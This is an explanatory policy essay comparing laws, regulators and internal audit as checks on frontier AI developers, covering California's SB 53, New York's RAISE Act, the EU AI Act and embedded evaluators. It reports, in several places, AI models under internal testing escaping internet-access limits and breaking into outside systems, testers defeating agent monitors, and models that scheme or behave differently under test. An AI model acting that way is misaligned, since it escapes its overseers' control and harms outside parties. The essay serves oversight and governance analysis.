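# External governance and internal assurance of AI developers: what each constrains and what it costs in competitiveness

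## What external governance and internal assurance are, and how to tell whether they work

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are subject to two kinds of check. External governance is rules and oversight from bodies a company does not control, such as legislatures, regulators and courts. Internal assurance is work inside a company that gives its managers and board evidence on whether its safety controls work. Independent evaluators and auditors fall somewhere between the two, since they come from outside but usually operate on terms the company has agreed to.

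Some of the danger arises before a model is released, and a check that looked only at released products would miss it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues recount in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

### From training to release

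A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines that limit by performance and includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) uses computing power instead. Under the bill, a frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. A company that finds a way to train with less computation might match the best models and stay under this threshold. However, a compute threshold lets a company work out before training whether the law will cover it.

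OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the usual route from training to release. Training produces checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive stages. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published document on which risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, independent groups have also tested early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they examined areas such as long autonomous work, laboratory planning, offensive hacking and scheming (the covert pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend). Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that included pre-release checkpoints.

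These results matter for safety only if they can affect the release gate, the decision point where a model must meet stated conditions to be released. A model that passes goes to customers, and the developer typically publishes a system card, a document describing the model's behaviour and risks.

The gate leaves a gap because developers use models for their own research well before customers get them. California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. The law covers internal use separately, by requiring a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively in-house.

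### Governance, assurance, control and audit

People use the words "external", "governance", "internal" and "assurance" loosely, and the auditing profession has the most exact definitions. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines governance as the "processes and structures implemented by the board" to inform, direct, manage and monitor what an organisation does. Governance in this sense happens inside the company. External governance does similar work from outside, through people over whom the company's board has no authority.

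The IIA defines a control as "any action taken by management, the board, and other parties to manage risk". That is very broad. For AI developers, it is more useful to define a control narrowly, as a specific safeguard such as a test that a model must pass or a sign-off that a named person must give before release.

Assurance is a statement about those safeguards. The IIA describes it as intended to raise stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes, judged against established criteria. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adds that evidence must support the statement, and defines it as a claim that the processes are effective. Both definitions favour positive findings, but a finding that a safeguard does not work is also assurance evidence, and is often more valuable.

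An audit is one way to produce assurance. Brundage and colleagues distinguish it from two simpler activities. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or its developer. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, and it can draw on both. Internal audit is a company function that reports to the board and is independent of the teams it examines. A third-party audit comes from an independent outside body with access to non-public information, so a researcher who tests a chatbot through its public website has done an evaluation but not an audit.

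An assessment at Anthropic in March 2026 shows how controls, assurance and governance relate. Anthropic runs monitors that watch its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on the company's own systems. A staff member from METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of these monitors. Charnock and colleagues report that the tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. The monitors are controls, METR's findings are assurance, and Anthropic's arrangements for deciding who reads the findings and who must act on them are part of governance.

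METR's findings did not fix anything by themselves, and a company could commission a dozen audits without fixing a single weakness. That is the reason for saying that assurance is not a control, although the IIA's wording could be read to include an audit, and staff may well take more care when they expect an inspection.

### Who sees the evidence, and who can force a change?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists among the accord's steps "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to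 evaluate the auditors' reports. It is hard to judge from this vocabulary how strong the arrangement is.

It is more useful to ask who sees the evidence and who can force a change. Under the accord, the auditor and the board committee see the evidence, but only the company can force a change. Trump called the accord "morally binding". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) noted that by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

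A single law can give different people access to different information. In California, the public can read a large developer's framework, except for parts redacted to protect trade secrets or security. By default, the state's Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months. These summaries are exempt from the public-records law.

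### Four hard cases

Some evaluators work under contract with the developer they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company, which are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks, its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Transluce takes no fee, so the limits on its work come from the contract rather than from payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models.

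A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings and the public gets part of them, but only OpenAI's executives and directors can order a change. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, so it can apply public pressure, but judged by who holds power, this is an internal check that outsiders carry out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger version, which involved six people for four months and an agreed right to explain the limits of the work in public. Readers can learn from those explanations how much evidence they are missing, but no one gains new power over OpenAI.

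Under enforced self-regulation, a company writes its own rules and the state holds it to them. California requires each large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous. The developer chooses the thresholds and may change them, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The state can enforce the framework with civil penalties but has much less say over what it contains, so the check is external mainly in its enforcement.

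A company can also hand its internal audit to an outside firm. The IIA calls this outsourcing, or cosourcing if the firm does only part of the work, and its definition of an internal audit function refers to a professional individual or group without requiring that they be employees. Gomez and colleagues expect full outsourcing to ease worries about independence but increase the security exposure, because more sensitive information leaves the company. An outsourced audit is still internal, because the auditors' evidence goes to the board and the board decides what to do about it.

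The remaining case is a government tester placed inside a company. Charnock and colleagues point out that American law provides for on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but the embedded assessors they describe in AI have come from private organisations. Government testers have instead examined models before release with the developers' consent, which can lapse. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the White House wanted an American review first.

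The American testing centre has stopped publishing its reports, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10. A government tester would see more by working inside a developer. But unless a statute let the tester's agency stop a release, the developer could read the findings and release the model anyway, and the public might never learn what the tester found.

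### When a check constrains a developer

A check constrains a developer when it makes the developer do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. Showing this requires comparing what the developer did with what it would have done without the check, which nobody can observe.

A published policy supplies only one side of that comparison. California's legislature stated in the findings that open its law that the major developers had already made such frameworks a voluntary industry practice, so a framework that one of those companies publishes now cannot show what the law added. Any effect would have to appear elsewhere, perhaps in a developer that previously reported little, or in one that keeps a promise it would have dropped if there were no penalty.

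The wording of the policies weakens the inference further. Of the three that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic's provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's commits the company to working with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer could arguably go a year with no outside evaluation without breaching any of these.

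Even a specific promise can be weak evidence of what a developer will do. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to admit evaluators with employee-level access. Safety researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the pilot programme that followed in November falls far short of that. Transluce, one of the evaluators, writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything".

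OpenAI did take on some burden by admitting the evaluators, but it is hard to tell why it did so. Anthropic had made a similar pledge shortly before, the Hugging Face break-in was recent, and the White House accord, which OpenAI gives as its reason, asked for an outside auditor. Any of these alone might have been enough.

Better evidence would be a decision that changed, such as a release that managers postponed after a failed test, or safety spending that rose at companies under a new rule and stayed flat at similar companies outside it. The closest evidence in AI comes from government testing. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems before release and that the developers then addressed them. It is unclear whether the developers' own staff would have caught the same problems, or what the repairs cost.

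A gate that has never blocked a release may have a large effect or none, because a company that expects a strict review may fix its weaknesses early. Constraining a developer also doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could decay into a "checkbox exercise", which would cost a developer real money without improving safety.

### Competitiveness, for a company and for a country

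Competitiveness is a developer's ability to keep pace with rivals in capability, release timing, revenue, capital and staff. Benchmark scores roughly measure capability, and release timing is measured in days. Revenue and capital appear in accounts and funding rounds. Staff is harder to measure, but a company can track whom it hires and whom it loses to rivals.

A check can move these measures in different directions. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a two-week delay for testing would take up about an eighth of a cycle. They expect the most friction from audits of the models themselves, which directly delay releases, and the least from audits of decision rights and oversight. But a check might also increase revenue. Brundage and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit would help a developer win government and regulated customers and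 obtain insurance. This is a forecast by advocates of auditing, but it does mean that a late release alone cannot show whether a check has hurt a company.

All of these measures are relative, so it matters whether a developer's competitors face the same requirements. If one American developer submits to audits and its rivals do not, it may fall behind them with little effect on the country's position. A law that binds every American developer equally could leave their ranking unchanged but slow them all against Chinese competitors. A country's competitiveness therefore needs separate measures, such as how its best models compare with the best from abroad and where capital and researchers go. Gomez and colleagues note that the rivalry between the United States and China has made leadership in frontier AI a question of national security. In political debate, people can easily mistake harm to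 one company's competitiveness for harm to the country's.

One argument is that competition weakens internal safeguards, because a developer that delays a release to follow its own rules falls behind its rivals, and it can relax those rules. Another is that external rules make developers less competitive, because compliance takes time, money and staff that rivals not subject to the rules can spend on better models.

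## How internal assurance works inside an AI developer

If competition weakens a developer's safeguards, somebody inside the company has to notice and tell the people who can act. Most listed companies, and banks in particular, divide this work using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. Schuett applied the model to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), and argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI developers should follow these companies' example.

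### The three lines

The first line consists of the teams that build and run controls. At a frontier developer, these include the researchers who train and test a model, the engineers who build filters against harmful answers, and the security staff who protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). The second line consists of risk and compliance staff, who advise and monitor those teams and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, whose head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board.

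Many companies also have a chief risk officer. Schuett explains that this officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that assessment. For example, a risk officer might report that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. The audit executive might add that the testers gave the model only one attempt at each question, so the result probably understates what it can do.

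The board needs both accounts because its non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the board) is responsible for a job but relies on another (the executives) that knows more about it.

AI developers do not clearly separate the role of making decisions from the role of challenging them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and also oversees how the company carries out its safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether this officer makes the decisions or challenges them.

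OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence on a model's dangers and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can also decide without the group. OpenAI's Preparedness team has compiled much of that evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure who now does OpenAI's second-line work.

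### The case for internal audit, and its limits

Schuett's argument rests largely on conflicts of interest. The people who build a model often run its safety tests too, and they have strong incentives to release it quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. They might also never test for a particular capability, and laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. Most tests record only how a model behaves, so their results would be misleading if a model could detect a test and behave differently during it. Internal auditors could examine how the team chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and check how well the tests generalise by trying to predict later results from early ones.

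The incentives are even stronger when a safety framework calls for a pause. Stopping would be very expensive, so the staff who judge whether the safeguards are good enough have a reason to approve them. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview those involved and read the documents to check whether staff are really following the framework or only completing the formalities.

Schuett also expects internal audit to give directors better information. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and some of the directors then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. They reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them. Schuett does not claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome. He adds that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, though he acknowledges that this is not a usual part of their job. Auditors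 are independent of management but inside the company, where sensitive information can stay confidential.

Schuett concedes three limits, and one is that audits add friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He replies that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made factual mistakes in a public demonstration. However, an audit of safety controls might not have caught those mistakes.

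Managers can also capture the auditors by informally influencing people who are officially independent. This seems more serious than friction, because a board that trusts a captured auditor may be worse off than a board that knows it has no auditor. The remaining limit is staff, since few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

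Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. However, this may be because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors, and none of the studies covered an AI developer.

### One audit from start to finish

Gomez and colleagues describe a five-stage audit, using an invented developer as the example. The auditors first read the company's strategic plans, board papers and safety framework to learn its goals and how much risk it accepts.

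They then list the main risks and score each for likelihood and impact. In the example, a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing the model scores 15 and is rising. The risk that the company's own tests miss a dangerous capability scores 10, and staff misuse of an unreleased model scores 8.

For the cyberattack, the auditors trace how the harm could happen and mark each point where a control might prevent it. These points include the test for hacking ability, the filter that blocks harmful answers, the monitoring of customers' use, the incident response team and the decision to release. The auditors could examine each one separately.

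Internal audit does not have time to examine everything, so the chief audit executive drafts a plan for the board to approve. In the example, the plan allots 100 days in the first quarter to the test for hacking ability, 100 days in the second to the filters and 80 in the third to incident response. The test comes first partly because the other controls depend on it. A company that does not know its model can hack has little reason to filter or monitor for hacking.

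During fieldwork, the auditors ask whether each control is well designed and whether it works in practice. For incident response, they read the written procedures and logs and interview the team. In one example, they find that the logs kept too little of users' conversations to show what had gone wrong, because a routine deletion rule had erased the data before anyone investigated. An auditor who read only the procedures could easily have missed this.

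In their report, the auditors rate the finding as medium and recommend keeping suspicious conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. Management responds with a planned action and a due date, and the report names the owner, in this case the information security team. The report goes to management and the board. Before closing the finding, the auditors ask for evidence that the fix was made in full.

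### What a clean sample can show

Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors test a release gate by looking for any model that the company released despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. They also suggest checking cryptographically that the released version is the one the safety teams tested.

Suppose an auditor draws 20 past releases at random, runs these checks, and finds that nobody bypassed the gate. If the true share of releases that bypassed it is *p*, the probability of drawing 20 clean releases is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

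*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The auditor may tell the board that the sample contained no bypasses, and that if staff had bypassed the gate in more than about 14% of releases, there would have been less than a one in twenty chance of finding none. This is reasonable evidence that staff do not routinely bypass the gate, but it does not show that the gate always works. Nor does it mean that the bypass rate is 14%, since the true rate could well be zero.

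The auditor also cannot say that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 14%, because that would require an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, the 95% limit is 13.3%, but an auditor who already had reason to suspect bypasses should arrive at a higher figure.

A larger sample would help, but AI developers make few major releases. The upper bound falls below 5% after 59 clean releases and below 1% after 299. At about one major release every 110 days, a developer would need almost 18 years to make 59.

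The calculation treats the 20 releases as a sample from a very large number of releases. If the company has made only 40, the same clean sample puts the upper limit on bypasses at four, or 10%. Checking all 40 would remove the sampling error for past releases, so for major models the auditor should probably check every release.

Even then, the result depends on the auditor recognising a bypass. If the records reveal only half of all bypasses, the upper bound for the sample of 20 doubles to about 28%. A list of releases may also leave out models the company uses only in-house. And a random sample gives a minor update the same weight as the most dangerous model, although staff are probably most tempted to skip the gate when a rival has just launched something better. It would make sense for the auditor to examine the most hurried releases as well, but to leave them out of the calculation because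 they are not a random sample.

### Four choices in designing an audit function

The first choice in Gomez and colleagues' analysis is what to audit. Audits of the models provide the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. They also go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and they don't protect the model's weights from theft. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid for longer and can use methods from ordinary IT auditing. They can show whether the company would detect a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

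Governance audits examine who makes decisions and with what information. They are the cheapest audits and stay valid longest, but they can miss technical problems. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet its staff left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Auditing at all three levels reduces the chance of missing such problems but costs the most.

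A developer must also decide who will audit it. Its own employees know the systems and already work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Auditors drawn from the safety teams may have to examine controls they recently helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and brings established methods, but it knows less about the company and may want to sell it consulting services.

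Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in specialists. They point to METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR did not directly inspect much of the sensitive evidence, which protected Anthropic's secrets but left METR relying heavily on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions.

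Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Annual audits may suit an AI developer's decision-making structures, but a year-old finding could be about a model the company has already replaced. Quarterly audits would give more current findings, but would take more time from engineers and safety staff who have other urgent work.

After an incident, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks, which is still between a third and a half of the interval between major releases. Automated checks can run continuously with little disruption, but they are expensive to build and handle large amounts of sensitive data, and somebody has to audit the checks too.

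The last choice is how much the auditors may see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four types of information.

| Type of information | Examples | What auditors cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who has authority over a release |
| Procedural | Written procedures, testing methods, system documents | Whether a control is well designed |
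| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure |
| Technical | Model weights, system logs, test results, code | Whether models and automated safeguards behave as the company describes |

The security risk generally increases down the table. A leaked organisation chart might embarrass the developer, while leaked weights would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. Developers can reduce the risk by having auditors work in a room with no outside network connection, or by limiting how long auditors have access and how much they can extract. OpenAI used time and rate limits when Apollo Research examined the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a developer still refuses access, the auditors should say they can give only limited assurance and explain what they could not test.

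### The duty in the European Code of Practice

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to some of this. Signing is voluntary, but it gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which carries fines. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring how the company manages them, and providing assurance. Oversight belongs to the board or a similar body, and the other three duties correspond closely to the three lines.

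The Code requires a signatory to give its board, or another suitable independent body, internal assurance that its risk processes are adequate, with external assurance "as appropriate". A large developer can do this by giving the job to someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". The Code lists internal audit as a possible assurance provider only "if available", so a signatory does not need a department with that name, but someone must have the job of telling the board whether the safeguards are adequate.

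The Code is stricter about the second line. A large developer is presumed to have met the duty only if it assigns risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development.

Signatories must also assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after they put a model on the market. The assessment must list each departure from the framework and the reason for it, so it should reveal any bypassed release gate that the company knows about. But the provision on these assessments does not require the people who compile the list to be independent of the teams that bypassed the gate. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees these developers, can ask for records of key risk decisions, which gives the company some reason to report departures honestly.

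### Which developers have disclosed an internal audit function

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025, including their commitments on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%, because its framework falls under company procedures that include independent internal audit. It was unclear whether Microsoft's auditors examine AI risks and controls or only check that staff followed procedure. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% for promising internal audits of compliance. Anthropic also scored 25%, for independent validation of its risk assessments and internal compliance reviews, but did not specify an internal audit function. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%. The other seven, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, scored zero.

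The scores cover only what the companies published, and some may do more. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia very probably have auditors who could examine AI safety controls, but their AI frameworks did not commit them to doing so. Some developers also have teams that do part of an internal auditor's work. Anthropic, for instance, has a team whose job is to show how its alignment methods could fail. Schuett knew of that team when he wrote in 2024 that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function.

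Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in April 2026, so their scores may be out of date. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) still recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up a way to audit its framework. OpenAI and xAI had not updated their frameworks since 2025, so the December findings should still apply to them.

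On the public evidence, no leading developer has clearly disclosed an internal audit function that tests its AI safety controls and reports to its board, though Microsoft comes closest.

### Who above management can stop a release

An audit report matters most if its readers can overrule management. At Anthropic, one such group might be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

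Anthropic's trust has mostly indirect power over a release. Under the version of the company's framework that Stelling and colleagues read in 2025, Anthropic consulted the trust on policy changes and sent it reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but the trust had no veto. It could replace directors who ignored a warning, though this might take longer than the release.

The trust can at least bring in outsiders in some cases. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic must get an external review when it significantly redacts a risk report on a highly capable model, and the trust is one of the parties that can decide a redaction is significant. The founders' share is a weaker check, because the founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive. It protects the company from shareholders who want faster releases, but it also prevents shareholders who want slower releases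 from outvoting the founders.

OpenAI has a more direct arrangement. Its board has a Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Сизов (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. The company's framework describes a somewhat weaker power, under which the committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them where necessary. The difference matters if the directors do nothing, because a release that needs the committee's approval would then be blocked, while one that the board can only reverse would go ahead.

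Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop a key method for training language models with human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Management may find it harder to capture a director who says this publicly. But he can act only on what he learns, and Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) describes incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, which authority over releases alone would not cover.

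Other developers disclose less about who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

### Auditors can report but not forbid

The main objection to internal audit is that it cannot stop anything. Management can accept a finding that a team skipped the release gate, promise to fix the problem by next quarter, and release the next model anyway.

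Auditors with a veto would share responsibility for each release, and the next year they would be auditing their own decisions. If somebody needs the power to forbid a release, it is better to give it to the second line or a board committee and let the auditors check how it is used.

Defenders of internal audit can reply that a dated finding with a named owner makes it much harder for directors to say later that they did not know about a problem. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignored serious warnings, a rule that goes back to the *Caremark* decision of 1996. The rule can also apply to directors who never set up a way to receive warnings, so ignorance was already not a complete defence. These suits seldom succeed, and any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people its product harmed.

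The threat of liability might also make audits less candid. If a written finding could later help someone sue the directors, managers have more reason to press for softer wording or a narrower audit, the kind of informal influence Schuett warns about. Directors who know about a problem may still be unable to act on it, as the 2023 attempt to remove Altman suggests.

The reply is strongest where the directors who receive the report can also stop the release. If OpenAI's committee does have the final say, it could delay a model within days of a finding that a team had skipped its safety tests. At Google DeepMind, the same finding might not reach anyone outside management with clear authority to act. No leading developer has clearly disclosed an internal audit function, and there is no known case of an internal audit delaying a release or of a board going ahead after reading a bad report.

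## What laws, regulators and courts can make a developer do

Directors can approve a release despite a bad audit report, but a legislature, regulator or court can make a developer publish information, report incidents, pay a penalty or, in some cases, take a model off the market. The main laws written for frontier developers, in California, New York and the European Union, rely mostly on publication and reporting, and none requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model.

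### The laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially differed from SB 53, but the final version adopted California's definition of the models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's AI Act regulates many kinds of AI and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

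| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same model definition and revenue line | Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market; heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
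| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; file disclosures; report incidents | Keep technical documents and summarise the training data; for systemic-risk models, also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| Who sees the results | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services sees incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | The public sees frameworks; a new office in the Department of Financial Services sees disclosures and incident reports | The EU's AI Office; companies that build on the model see some documents; the public sees the training-data summary |
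| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

In California, a frontier developer's duties and exposure to penalties depend partly on its size. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model, including details such as its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the penalty clause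 covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

California's lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, their changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limiting some categories of critical incident to those that actually cause harm.

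The last of these changes matters for events like the break-in at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The category that best fits the break-in is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that SB 53 did not require it to report the break-in.

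New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum penalties were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any after that, but negotiations cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed the amended version in March 2026. The amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new office inside the department will hold the rulemaking power. This could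 make New York's law easier to adapt than California's, where most changes require another vote by the legislature.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and require it to reduce a risk or, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Neither state law gives a regulator a comparable power. However, the EU duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before that point. A model that a company uses only for its own research in California could stay outside the Act for a long time.

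### How a compute threshold can miss its target

SB 53's findings state that the law should keep up with the frontier of AI development without burdening smaller companies behind it. The legislature based the threshold on training computation because it is easier to measure than capability, and the two had risen together for years. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) by the developer.

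On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic counts operations as California law does, some of the most capable models in the world do not meet the state's definition of a "frontier model."

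Anthropic very probably remains a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all". But nearly all the duties in SB 53 apply only to a developer's frontier models.

| Duty under SB 53 for a large developer | Model above 10²⁶ operations | Model below 10²⁶, where the company has another above it | Model from a company that has never begun one above 10²⁶ |
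|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a published safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a report on release | Yes | No | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical incidents | Yes | Encouraged | No |
| Follow the law's whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No |

The whistleblower rules still apply because they cover "foundation models", a broader category with no compute threshold. Suppose an employee who manages catastrophic risks at Anthropic believes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could help someone build a biological weapon. The company must not punish that employee for telling the attorney general. It must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and share them with its officers and directors every quarter. But SB 53 would not require the company to publish a risk assessment of the model.

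A company may choose to apply its safety framework to powerful models below the threshold, but the law would not punish it for stopping. Increasingly capable models will also fall below the threshold as training methods improve. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a model just below the threshold would be as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁶ operations when the law passed. A fixed threshold can also catch a large but inefficient model that is no more dangerous than older ones.

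People outside the company also have difficulty checking the count. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify them. The legislature would have to make any changes.

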